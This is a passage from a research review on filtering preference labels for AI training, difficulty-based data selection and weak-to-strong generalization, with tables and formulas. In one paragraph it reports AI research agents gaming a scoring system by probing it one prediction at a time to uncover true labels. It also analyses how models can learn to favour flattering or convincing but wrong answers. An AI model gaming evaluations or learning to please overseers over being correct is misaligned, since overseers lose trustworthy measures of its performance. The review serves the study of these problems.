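| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Few labels in either dataset favor the wrong response. Most PKU-SafeRLHF comparisons are between two harmful answers, and the annotators may well have been right about which was worse. The mistake comes later, when a developer treats "safer" as "safe" and trains a model to imitate the chosen answers. When the researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's safety judgments against people's on 200 other responses, the two agreed on 93%, and 13 of GPT-4o-mini's 14 errors were unsafe responses that it labeled safe.

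Neither kind of filter can fix the dataset's shortage of comparisons in which a safe answer wins, because filters only remove data. Annotators can agree unanimously that one harmful answer is much less harmful than another, and the comparison then passes with a wide margin. Kumar and colleagues trained only on the cleaned pairs, so their experiments don't show how much harm the removed pairs would have done.

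Working conditions might also bias a whole dataset. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that long exposure to distressing material could change which answers annotators reward. They offer this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have no measurements yet. Suppose 70% of rested annotators prefer a frank answer to a soothing one, but only 40% of strained ones do. If half of the labels come from strained annotators, the frank answer wins 55% of the time, and collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes that estimate more precise. If nearly everyone is strained, the soothing answer wins and agreement rises.

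### When the judges disagree

Judges share only some of their errors and often disagree about wrong answers. Even at the highest error rate for the first reading model in Wen and colleagues' study, three independent evaluators would disagree on 68% of the wrong answers, and an agreement filter would drop these. The three AI models that reviewed suspicious labels for Song and colleagues also disagreed often.

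Experts can also disagree widely. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI answers to messages about mental health, using a shared rubric they had been calibrated on. Agreement on the parts of the rubric ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, well below the 0.40 that researchers usually treat as the minimum. In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent but conflicting reasons for their ratings. One put safety first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third gave more weight to culture.

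Some of this disagreement might disappear if the psychiatrists compared two answers instead of rating each one. Some were consistently stricter than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale, but a strict and a lenient rater can still agree on which answer is better. Their reasons suggest, though, that they would often choose differently. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm and least about answers on attention-deficit disorder, so a filter that required them to agree would remove the most data where a bad answer could be fatal.

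## What is lost when hard comparisons are removed

Requiring the psychiatrists to agree would have removed hard cases, and other filters remove them too. But a comparison can be hard in some senses and easy in others.

### Three meanings of "hard"

A comparison is contested if people disagree about it, late-learned if the model in training is slow to favor the chosen answer or never does, and demanding if a judge needs skill or knowledge to get it right.

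The choice between the two goldfish poems is contested, but making it takes no special skill. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a comparison whose prompt asks for the sum of 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. Anyone with a calculator would choose the right answer, yet this comparison was harder for a 7-billion-parameter model to learn than about 60% of the dataset.

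They also print three of the comparisons that were hardest for the same model. In one, a user asks for punctuation in a phrase about a ferry trip. The rejected answer only punctuates the phrase, while the chosen answer also adds a long, unrequested description of the scenery. The model probably learned this comparison late because the label is wrong, so a filter that drops late-learned comparisons can remove mislabeled cases as well as demanding ones.

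The different kinds of difficulty overlap less than one might expect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, a reward model scored the two answers almost as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared what is hard for models with what is hard for people. For each of six sets of test questions, they collected the results of more than 4,000 language models and fitted a formula from educational testing:

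$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers question } i \text{ correctly}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\beta_i)}}$$

This formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula, with a model's ability $\theta_j$ and a question's difficulty $\beta_i$ in place of the two answers' scores. The estimated difficulties correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems. The number of reasoning steps correlated with estimated difficulty at 0.49 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but at −0.08 on MATH.

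### Dropping what the model learns last

Gao, Li and colleagues' method, Selective DPO, removes comparisons that models learn late. They split the dataset in half at random, trained a model on each half with DPO, and used each model to compute the loss on the half it had not seen. The loss for each comparison is $-\log \sigma(g)$, where $g$ is the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. They did this three times and averaged the three losses for each comparison. They then trained the final model on the half of the data with the lowest average loss, from easy to hard.

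Gao, Li and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of GPT-4-Turbo. The win rate was 16 points higher than with DPO on the whole dataset for one model and 10 points higher for another. They acknowledge that some of the gain came from longer answers, but most of it remained after a correction for length. Scores on GSM8K, a math benchmark, fell.

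| Model and training data | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, all comparisons | 12.5% | 15.1% | 30.4% |
| Mistral 7B, easiest half | 28.9% | 27.1% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, all comparisons | 15.5% | 18.2% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, easiest half | 25.3% | 24.9% | 48.8% |

Two other models lost 1 to 2 points on GSM8K. A developer who looked only at the win rate would have missed Mistral's fall. Part of that fall came from the scoring program, which often didn't recognize right answers that the model gave in a chatty style. But Gao, Li and colleagues also blame the missing maths examples, and keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% brought Mistral's score back up to 28.6%.

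The filter removes the labels with the highest loss first. The loss is 0.13 when the scores favor the chosen answer by 2, 0.69 when they are tied, and 2.13 when they favor the rejected answer by 2. The filter therefore removes labels that contradict the scoring models' rankings before it removes close calls. In the flawed-proof example, it would drop the 200 accurate labels, with a loss of 1.61 each, before the 800 that reward flattery, with a loss of 0.22 each.

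Gao, Li and colleagues argue that hard comparisons hurt performance mainly because they exceed the model's abilities, not because their labels are wrong. To test this, they reversed the labels of the hardest 40%, and performance still declined when training reached those comparisons. Changing the learning rate or mixing in random examples didn't prevent the decline.

Reversing the labels is a weaker test than it seems, because it improves the data only if more than half of the reversed labels were wrong. If a third were wrong, reversing every label would raise that share to two thirds. The result is therefore good evidence that the hardest 40% of comparisons were not mostly mislabeled, but a large minority could have been. A more selective test supports the paper's view better. Reversing only the labels that a separate reward model rejected raised the win rate by just 0.6 points for Mistral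 and 0.4 for Llama. Still, hard comparisons did more damage in UltraFeedback, which has known labeling errors, than in a smaller and cleaner dataset, so wrong labels probably explain some of the harm.

The best evidence that the right amount of filtering depends on a model's ability comes from three sizes of the same model. The best share of the data to keep was 64% at 3 billion parameters, 71% at 7 billion and 81% at 14 billion. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from curves fitted to ten runs per size on one small dataset, with a reward model as the judge. The upward trend is plausible, since a larger model can learn from comparisons that only confuse a smaller one.

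This matters when the model in training is stronger than its judges. Suppose a developer has the 3-billion-parameter model rank 1,000 comparisons by difficulty, then trains the 14-billion-parameter model on the easiest 640, the share that works best for the smaller model. If the two models rank the comparisons alike, the developer has discarded about 170 that were too hard for the smaller model but that the larger one could have used. Gao, Li and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model benefited from training with the 3-billion model's ranking, but somewhat less than with its own.

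An agreement filter has a similar problem, because its cut-off depends on what the judges find hard, not on what the student can learn. But the labels in these experiments came largely from AI judges stronger than the students. Weaker judges would make more mistakes on hard comparisons, so the stronger student would gain less from keeping those labels as they are.

### Keeping the smallest gaps

Qi, Xu and Jin (August 2025) also report gains from nearly the opposite method. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, they rank comparisons by the same kind of gap and keep the 10% with the smallest gaps.

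| | Selective DPO | Small-gap selection |
|---|---|---|
| Model that scores the comparisons | Trained on the other half of the same dataset | A separate model, already trained on other preferences |
| What is kept | Usually the half with the largest gaps | The tenth with the smallest gaps |
| What it trains | Assistants | Assistants and reward models |

On UltraFeedback, the assistant trained on the selected tenth had a win rate of 19.5%, compared with 17.5% for a random tenth and 16.8% for the whole dataset. It also beat both alternatives on the three other datasets, usually by 1 to 2 points. Reward models trained on the selected tenth beat those trained on a random tenth on all four datasets, but they beat those trained on the full data on only one.

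Qi and colleagues justify the method by the strength of the training signal. That strength, $\sigma(-g)$, is 0.5 when the gap $g$ is zero and only 0.12 when the gap is 2, so the model learns little from a clear-cut comparison. But the strength is 0.88 when the gap is −2, so a wrong label can give a stronger signal than a right one, and the argument works only if few labels are wrong.

Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the signed gap, so they select the most negative gaps before any close calls. If their scoring model gave the higher score to the response the labeler rejected in about a quarter of pairs, as the ten reward models did on Anthropic's data, the selected tenth would contain only such pairs and no close calls.

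The amount of data kept might explain why the two methods give different results. The easiest comparisons can be trivial. In the three easiest that Gao, Li and colleagues print, the rejected answers are full of giggling and baby talk, and a model needs few examples to learn to avoid that. A developer who keeps half the dataset can include many harder comparisons too, but the easiest tenth may contain little besides trivial ones. Qi and colleagues tried Selective DPO with only a tenth of the data, and on three of the four datasets the resulting assistants did no better than those trained on randomly selected data. Gao, Li and colleagues had already warned that keeping too little data limits the model to the simplest examples.

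But the hardest tenth of comparisons did better than a random tenth, which we would not expect if the hardest comparisons were harmful. Differences between the scoring models may explain the conflicting results. Selective DPO's scorers are trained on the dataset they filter, whereas Qi and colleagues' scorer was trained on other data, so the two methods may rate different comparisons as hard. Qi and colleagues got similar results with two other outside scorers, but they did not try one trained on the dataset itself. Researchers could settle the question by testing both methods with the same scorer, student and amount of data.

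Selecting comparisons with small gaps doesn't preserve the demanding cases either. On Skywork's data, the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions was 83.5% after training on everything, 63.4% after training on a random tenth, and 61.4% after training on the comparisons with the smallest gaps. Most of that loss came from using so little data, but choosing "difficult" comparisons didn't reduce it.

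Dataset cartography, an older method that Swabha Swayamdipta and colleagues introduced in 2020, separates two of the cases that this ranking combines. It tracks the probability that a model gives each recorded label during training. If the probability keeps changing, the example is ambiguous to the model. If it stays low, the example is hard to learn, and the label is often wrong. They found that ambiguous examples contributed most to performance on new kinds of data, though models also needed some easy examples to learn. This suggests that developers should treat close calls differently from labels that consistently get a low probability. But "ambiguous" here describes the model's behavior, so the finding doesn't show that comparisons on which people disagree are useful.

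### Cleaner labels, easier questions

Mathematics makes it easier to see what a filter removes, because the questions have known answers and difficulty ratings. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had a small Llama 3 model answer each question ten times and used its most common answer as the label. They kept a question only if that answer came up often enough, which is like filtering by agreement among ten judges that are all the same model. They then trained a much larger Llama 3 model on the remaining questions and their labels.

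A stricter filter made the labels more accurate but left easier questions. On a scale of 1 to 5, average difficulty fell from 3.48 with no filter to 2.66 when all ten answers had to match. The share of questions on counting and probability also fell, from 10.8% to 4.3%.

Shi and colleagues recovered some of the discarded questions by using a better judge. They trained the large model on the kept questions, then had it answer each discarded question ten times. When its answers to a question were consistent, they added that answer to the training data. They then trained a fresh copy of the large model on the combined data. They repeated the experiment with two DeepSeek models.

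| Training data for the large model | Llama 3, GSM8K | Llama 3, MATH | DeepSeek, GSM8K | DeepSeek, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the small model's labels | 75.2% | 27.2% | 62.4% | 16.8% |
| Only the consistent labels | 80.3% | 34.4% | 71.1% | 21.2% |
| Consistent labels plus relabeled questions | 81.5% | 35.2% | 72.9% | 21.8% |

The filter produced most of the improvement, and relabeling added at most 2 points. The MATH test had only 500 questions, so Llama's last gain there amounted to four questions. With a well-chosen cut-off, the loss from discarding questions was therefore small compared with the benefit of cleaner labels.

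Too strict a filter lowered the score much more. On a larger test of about 5,000 MATH questions, the DeepSeek model scored 20.0% when the small model's answer had to come up at least 30% of the time, and 16.8% when the threshold was 50%. Relabeling the discarded questions raised the second score to 20.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of hard and varied questions. But a stricter filter also leaves fewer questions, so part of the decline may come from having less data.

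Hard questions helped only if their new labels were good enough, so those labels needed filtering too. In one test with Llama 3, adding only the large model's consistent answers raised the GSM8K score from 80.1% to 81.5%, but adding all of its answers lowered it to 78.8%.

The remedy may not work as well for preference comparisons. Ten failed attempts at a maths question will often produce several different answers, because there are many ways to be wrong, but a comparison has only two possible labels. A model swayed by confident praise may choose the flattering answer all ten times, so its consistency wouldn't show that it was right.

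### Whether easy examples are enough

Losing the hard cases would matter little if a model could learn what it needed from easy ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) trained models on easy examples with correct labels. Because the labels were correct, this experiment shows what is lost with the hard examples even if a filter removes every error.

In one experiment, researchers trained language models on chess puzzles rated below a cut-off between 800 and 1,300. The ratings are based on how often people solve each puzzle. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, often up to a rating of 1,500 or more. On puzzles rated 2,000 or above, they did no better than models with no puzzle training, and sometimes slightly worse.

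Language tasks went better. Burns and colleagues defined a question's difficulty by the smallest model that could reliably answer it, and kept the number of training examples the same at every level. Adding harder questions generally raised accuracy, but large models often did well after training on easy ones alone. Small models improved at first, then got worse once the questions exceeded their abilities. That decline agrees with Selective DPO's main claim, and wrong labels can't explain it here. In a preliminary test using GPT-4's difficulty ratings, models trained on the easiest 30% or 50% of questions did nearly as well as models trained on all of them. But GPT-4's ratings may have been noisy, so some of the "easy" questions may have been hard.

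Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, are more optimistic. They tested models on hard questions after giving them easy examples, hard examples or none, and measured the share of the benefit that easy examples provided:

$$\frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

If a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly with no examples, 60% with hard examples and 58% with easy ones, the easy examples provide 80% of the improvement that the hard ones do. Across four sets of questions, from third-grade science to college physics, this share was usually between 70% and 100%. Easy examples could even work better than hard ones when the hard ones had more wrong labels or cost more to collect. That is a good argument for filtering, since experts can get as many as 40% of specialized physics problems wrong.

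Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples bring out what a model already knows at every level of difficulty. Some of their tests put only eight or ten examples in the prompt, which can show a model what kind of answer is wanted but can hardly teach it physics. This might also explain the chess result, if the models had learned too little chess beforehand for the examples to bring out.

Kordi and colleagues found much weaker transfer. They sorted questions into ten groups by difficulty for models, then trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Models did best on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on, and some did worse on distant groups than before training. Neither easy nor hard examples consistently improved performance across the whole range.

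The definition of difficulty may explain part of the conflict. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures of difficulty, which Kordi and colleagues found nearly unrelated to what models find hard. Questions that are easy for people can therefore include many that are hard for models. An agreement filter, which removes what people find hard, may then leave more useful difficulty in the data than its developer expects. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Hase and colleagues also got good results with a model-based measure, and the chess ratings came from people.

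The training method may matter too. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to imitate correct answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, a 2026 paper on planning problems, reports that training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain imitation, and that reinforcement learning worked best. In *MetaLint* (2025), models trained to find violations of coding rules got better at applying harder rules after DPO on rules that are easy to check. Preference training may carry over from easy cases to hard ones better than Kordi and colleagues' results suggest.

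There is less evidence that developers should train on hard examples alone. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* (2025) reports that only the model trained on the hardest word problems improved on a mathematics competition, from 33.3% to 40.0%, which is a difference of one question out of 15. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), student models learned from a stronger model's feedback on their own answers. Those that practiced on a mixture of problems generally did better than those that practiced only on grade-school problems or only on very hard ones.

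All of these tasks have correct answers that don't depend on what overseers like. In preference training, the labels may also fail to distinguish correct answers from convincing ones. Suppose a developer keeps only proofs so simple that overseers catch every flaw. A student could then fit the remaining data perfectly by learning either to prefer the correct proof or to prefer the proof that overseers find convincing. Separating these two rules requires correctly labeled comparisons in which the convincing answer is wrong.

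## How a stronger model treats random and patterned errors

A student model with some prior knowledge of a task may copy its supervisor's mistakes or override them. If it overrides most of them, the developer gains little by filtering them out first.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether people could train models more capable than themselves. They had no such models to test, so they used a small model in place of the human trainer.

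1. They trained the small model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels for half of a dataset and had it label the other half.
2. They trained a much larger model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. For comparison, they trained a copy of the larger model on true labels. Its accuracy is called the strong ceiling.

The result is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

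If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 15/30, or 50%. A student that copied all of its supervisor's judgments, including the mistakes, would have a PGR of zero.

Students nearly always beat their supervisors. On 22 language tasks, they recovered more than 20% of the performance gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels, even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered more than half. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest supervisors but could recover more than 40% when the two models were close in size. Results were worst in reward modeling, on the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, where students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%.

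The "true" labels in the reward-modeling test were the choices of human labelers. The PGR on that task therefore measures how well a student predicts those choices, including the mistaken ones, and a student that answered correctly where the labelers were wrong would have scored lower.

These results started a line of research, and later methods have done much better on some tests. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes a search for such methods at Anthropic. Two people spent a week tuning four earlier methods on chat comparisons and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this to discover true labels by changing one prediction at a time. Their best method also worked on math and coding problems that had played no part in the search. But when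 the researchers tried another of the agents' top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

A high PGR can also be misleading. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on labels from weaker ones. The students often came close to the ceiling on the dataset they had trained on but did less well on others. One student beat its supervisor by 1.48 points on Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons but by only 0.52 on another safety dataset. In another case, the PGR was 1,537%. Such figures arise when the supervisor is almost as good as the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 80.0% and the ceiling is 80.1%, a student that scores 81.5% has a PGR of 1,500%.

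### Errors that cancel out and errors a student can learn

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 comparisons and gets 300 wrong. If the errors are scattered at random, about 70% of the labels are right on every kind of comparison. A student model that fits the labels as well as possible will score the better answer higher every time, by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The errors shrink the score gap but don't change which answer scores higher, so the student's accuracy can approach 100%. If the 300 errors are instead exactly the comparisons in which the worse answer flatters the user, the student can fit all 1,000 labels by learning to favor flattery. Its accuracy will be 70%, the same as the supervisor's.

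Burns and colleagues tested both cases on a set of science questions. They ran the questions through a mid-sized language model and recorded its internal activations, a list of numbers for each question. The supervisor was a simple classifier that saw only part of each list, and the student was a classifier that saw all of it. The student could therefore imitate the supervisor perfectly by ignoring the extra numbers. The student did little better than the supervisor and agreed with it much more often than the supervisor was right, so the student was copying errors.

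They then flipped some of the true labels at random until the set had the same error rate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on the flipped labels were far more accurate than the labels themselves.

A third version combined the two kinds of error. The researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from one of the imitable supervisors. The student averaged out these random errors but kept the patterned ones, so it ended up about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

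The language-task experiments compared six sets of labels that had the same share of errors, but in different places. The right-hand column below suggests a rough counterpart in preference data for each set.

| Which labels were wrong | Similar mistakes in preference data |
|---|---|
| The ones the weak supervisor got wrong | Mistakes of a less capable AI judge |
| A random selection | Misclicks |
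| Those on the longest prompts | Overseers skim long conversations |
| Those on the shortest prompts | Overseers misread terse requests |
| Those where the ceiling model was least confident | Mistakes on close calls |
| Those the ceiling model got right most confidently | Mistakes that a stronger model would find obvious |

The PGR varied widely across the six sets, although all were equally accurate. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training and never learned the mistakes. With the weak supervisor's own errors, they often improved at first and then began to copy the mistakes. When the errors were on the longest prompts, students began copying them much sooner, because prompt length is easy to detect.

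In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every prompt that gave the weak supervisor's answer and asked for the student's opinion, so the student could copy the supervisor just by reading that sentence. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. Changing the training objective to reward the student's own confident predictions raised it only to 0.046.

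This test is artificial, since nobody writes the overseer's verdict into the prompt. But a model that has read enough human writing may be able to predict the verdict. In that case, the easiest way to fit the labels is to learn what people will approve of.

### What a filter leaves for the student to learn

An agreement filter catches independent errors, which a student can average out anyway. Errors that overseers share pass the filter, and the student can learn them if they are patterned. The filter may therefore mostly remove errors that would have done little damage.

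In the earlier example with three judges, suppose the student can recognize the misleading tenth of the comparisons and has enough data to learn how often each kind of answer wins.

| Labels used for training | Ordinary comparisons | Misleading comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All majority labels | 94% right; gap of 2.7 for the better answer | 10% right; gap of 2.2 for the worse answer |
| Unanimous labels only | 99.5% right; gap of 5.2 for the better answer | 1.5% right; gap of 4.2 for the worse answer |

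The filter makes the data purer but doesn't change which answers the student prefers. The student still prefers the better answer on ordinary comparisons and the worse one on misleading comparisons, and the filter only makes it more confident in both. If no feature distinguishes the misleading comparisons from the ordinary ones, the student learns from a single group in which at least 86% of the labels are right. It then prefers the better answer on every comparison, with or without the filter.

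With limited data, random errors do have a cost. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the lead of right labels over wrong ones shrinks by a factor of $1-2\varepsilon$, while the random variation in the counts stays about as large. As a rough guide, $n$ such labels are worth

$$n(1-2\varepsilon)^2$$

correct ones. At 20% errors, 1,000 labels are worth about 360 correct ones, and at 40% they are worth 40. That fits the finding of Gao, Alon and Metzler that extra noise does much more harm when many labels are already wrong.

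By the same rule, the 9,000 majority labels on ordinary comparisons, 6.1% of which are wrong, carry about as much information as 6,900 correct labels. The roughly 5,560 that survive the filter carry about as much as 5,400 correct labels. Filtering loses more information than it gains because most of the discarded labels were right.

A close-call label with a 36% chance of being wrong is worth about a thirteenth of a correct one, and a student that gives every label equal weight may do better without it. This would explain why Gao, Alon and Metzler's assistants improved when the researchers dropped close calls where errors clustered, even though no student could have predicted those errors from the content.

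A filter can also remove patterned errors if other overseers don't share them. Suppose one AI judge labels 1,000 comparisons, and the longer answer is better in half of them. The judge gets all of those right, but it picks the longer answer in 200 of the 500 cases where the shorter one is better. The longer answer wins in 70% of its labels, and a student trained on them can learn the bias. A second judge without the bias would disagree on those 200 comparisons, so an agreement filter would drop them.

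Every remaining label is then correct, but the longer answer still wins 500 of the 800 comparisons, or 62.5%, because the filter removed only cases where the shorter answer was better. If the developer kept the 200 comparisons and used the second judge's labels for them, the share would be 50%.

### When a student can correct its supervisor

The experiments show that students override some errors and copy others, and researchers have proposed several theories about when each happens. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) assume that a good student treats similar inputs alike, such as paraphrases of the same text. If a wrongly labeled example resembles many correctly labeled ones, a student that copies the mistake will tend to get those wrong too. It then fits the labels worse overall, so training favors the correct answer.

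They measure how closely the two groups are connected with a number $c$. If $c$ is 0.8, any sufficiently large group containing half of the correctly labeled examples has at least 40% of the wrongly labeled ones among its neighbors. For a student whose answers never change under paraphrase, and which fits the labels well enough, they prove that

$$\text{student's error} \le \text{disagreement with the labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

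where $\alpha$ is the supervisor's error rate. When $c$ is above two thirds, the last term is negative, and the student can be more accurate than its supervisor.

One experiment tested this on film reviews. The supervisor was a crude rule that called a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse held, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier built on a language model's representation of the text. On negative reviews, $c$ was about 0.85, and the student cut the error rate from 11% to 4%. On positive reviews, $c$ was about 0.50, and the error rate went from 33% to 35%. The student corrected its supervisor in the class where the theory predicted it could, though these are the worst results of five training runs and the method for measuring $c$ is approximate.

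The student also did reasonably well on reviews that the rule had left unlabeled, with error rates of 16% and 29% for the two classes. Filtering out comparisons may therefore do less harm if similar ones remain with correct labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), which builds on this theory, attributes the correction to examples that contain both a pattern the supervisor can use and a harder one that only the student can use. If a filter removed those examples, the student would lose the data that connects the easy cases to the hard ones.

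In the flawed-proof example, most of the similar comparisons have the same mistake, so they reinforce it. A few correct labels among them wouldn't be enough to correct it, since the theory assumes that the supervisor is right more than half the time within each class.

Other results describe which of the supervisor's errors the student inherits. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) discusses a bound under which the student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the student's disagreement with the supervisor, apart from a correction term. The bound guarantees no improvement for a student that reproduces every label. Li and Cai say the student inherits the errors it can represent and filters out the rest. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in a linear model, where the student copies the supervisor's errors in the directions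 it learns and strongly dampens them elsewhere. Anything the supervisor is structurally unable to express also limits the student.

How much a student gains depends on the setting. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies an idealized network in which the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, so making the supervisor's error ten times smaller would make the student's a hundred times smaller. With other targets or training times, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

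How long the student trains also matters. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that when data is plentiful, a student that is a simple image-recognition network corrects wrong labels early in training but can lose this benefit if training continues. Burns and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models when the gap between supervisor and student was large. Stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modeling and 15 on language tasks. But they found that moment using true labels, which a developer would not have.

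### A bias that more data does not remove

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, are more pessimistic about training on weak labels. They distinguish a noisy supervisor, whose errors scatter around the truth, from a biased one, whose errors are consistently in one direction. A student learns more slowly from a noisy supervisor, but if the supervisor is biased, part of the error remains however many labels the student sees.

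In their model, training pulls the student toward the supervisor's labels, while a penalty of strength $\eta$ holds it near its starting point, as in RLHF. If $b_{\text{weak}}$ and $b_{\text{start}}$ are the biases of the supervisor and the starting model, then

$$\text{student's error} \ge \left(\frac{1}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_{\text{weak}}^2 + \left(\frac{\eta}{1+\eta}\right)^2 b_{\text{start}}^2$$

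plus a further term that is never negative. If both squared biases are 1, the right-hand side is smallest at $\eta = 1$, where it is 0.5. Adjusting the penalty trades one bias against the other, and no setting removes both.

In one example, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate, using answers from a weaker model, Falcon 7B. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in pirate style but named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman. After training on Falcon's answers, GPT-3.5 could no longer list words that rhyme with "instruct". The researchers got better results by showing GPT-3.5 a few of Falcon's answers as examples and having it answer the questions again. GPT-3.5 kept the pirate style and named Paul Newman, and they could then train on the new answers.

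This relabeling works when the strong model can infer what the supervisor was trying to teach and ignore the mistakes. A shared error may prevent that. If every label favors flattery, the strong model could reasonably infer that flattery is the lesson. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) proves a related limit in a more general model. Training directly on weak labels and relabeling with the strong model both leave an error that more data can't remove, because the weak labels can lead the strong model to infer the wrong task. An idealized procedure does better by correcting for that confusion, but the researchers say it may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

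These results are compatible with Lang and colleagues' because the two theories make different assumptions. Lang and colleagues assume that a stronger model copying the errors would contradict correct labels on similar inputs. Somerstep and colleagues allow a consistent bias across all the labels, so that there are no correct labels nearby for the model to contradict. Preference data probably contain both kinds of error.

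### Do larger models copy more errors?

Burns and colleagues found that larger student models agreed with their supervisor less often than smaller ones did, especially where the supervisor was wrong, even though larger models can fit more complicated patterns. They suggest that the errors of smaller pretrained models are hard for larger ones to reproduce, at least from limited data. If that holds for preference data, a stronger student would need less filtering.

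An earlier study of image recognition, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), suggests the opposite. It used confident learning to find likely errors in ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, and had people check them. It then ranked 34 models on only the 1,428 images where the reviewers agreed on a different label from the original. NASNet, a large model, ranked first against the original, wrong labels and 29th against the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller model, went from last to first with the corrected labels.

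None of the models had trained on these test images, so they could not have memorized the wrong labels. The larger models seem to have learned which mistakes the labelers tended to make. If the same is true of preference data, a stronger reward model could score better on held-out comparisons partly because it predicts overseers' mistakes better.

But how Northcutt and colleagues chose the images may exaggerate the reversal. They used ResNet-50, another model of the same family, to flag suspicious labels and propose alternatives, and included an image only if people accepted the proposal. That favors ResNet-50, which rose from 20th to 2nd, and probably the smaller ResNet too. On the full test set, correcting the labels left the rankings largely unchanged. The researchers also leave the cause of the reversal open. The larger models may have learned errors from the training labels, or their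 developers may have tuned them to do well on a test set with the same errors.

The two studies may differ because their errors had different sources. A small language model often errs because it lacks some ability, and a larger model may have no simple way to represent that lack. The ImageNet errors were mostly systematic confusions between categories, which a capable model can learn like any other pattern. Overseers' liking for flattery or confident answers seems closer to the ImageNet errors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models, trained on vast amounts of human writing, may imitate human errors more easily than their student models imitated small models' errors, and that their results may therefore be too optimistic.

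A student model can copy an error and still have learned the truth. On a selection of the language tasks, the researchers used true labels to train simple classifiers on a model's internal activations. Such classifiers were right 72% of the time with the original model, 78% after the model had trained on weak labels, and 82% with a model trained fully on true labels. Training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations, but the developer would still need some true labels to read them.

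## Experiments that filter a weak supervisor's labels

When researchers know the true answers, they can test a filter directly. They filter a weak supervisor's labels, train a student on what remains, and compare it with students trained on unfiltered or correct labels. In these tests, how much filtering helps depends on how inaccurate the original labels were and on what the filter uses to find errors.

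### Keeping only the most confident labels

In preliminary experiments, Burns and colleagues tried the simplest version of filtering, keeping only the 5% to 20% of examples in each label class on which the supervisor was most confident. The supervisor's confidence was usually a good guide to its accuracy, so the kept labels should have contained far fewer errors. Yet filtering helped students only when the labels were very bad, with about 60% of them correct. It no longer helped when 70% to 80% were correct, either on language tasks or in chess.

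The rough rule in the previous section suggests why. At 60% accuracy, 1,000 labels are worth only 40 correct ones, so training on the best 100 can easily work better than training on them all. At 80% accuracy, the full set is worth 360 correct labels, more than even a perfect set of 100. To match the full set, a perfect filter must keep 4% of the data at 60% accuracy, 16% at 70% and 36% at 80%. The rule assumes random errors, but a weak model's errors are partly systematic, so the close fit with Burns and colleagues' range may be partly luck.

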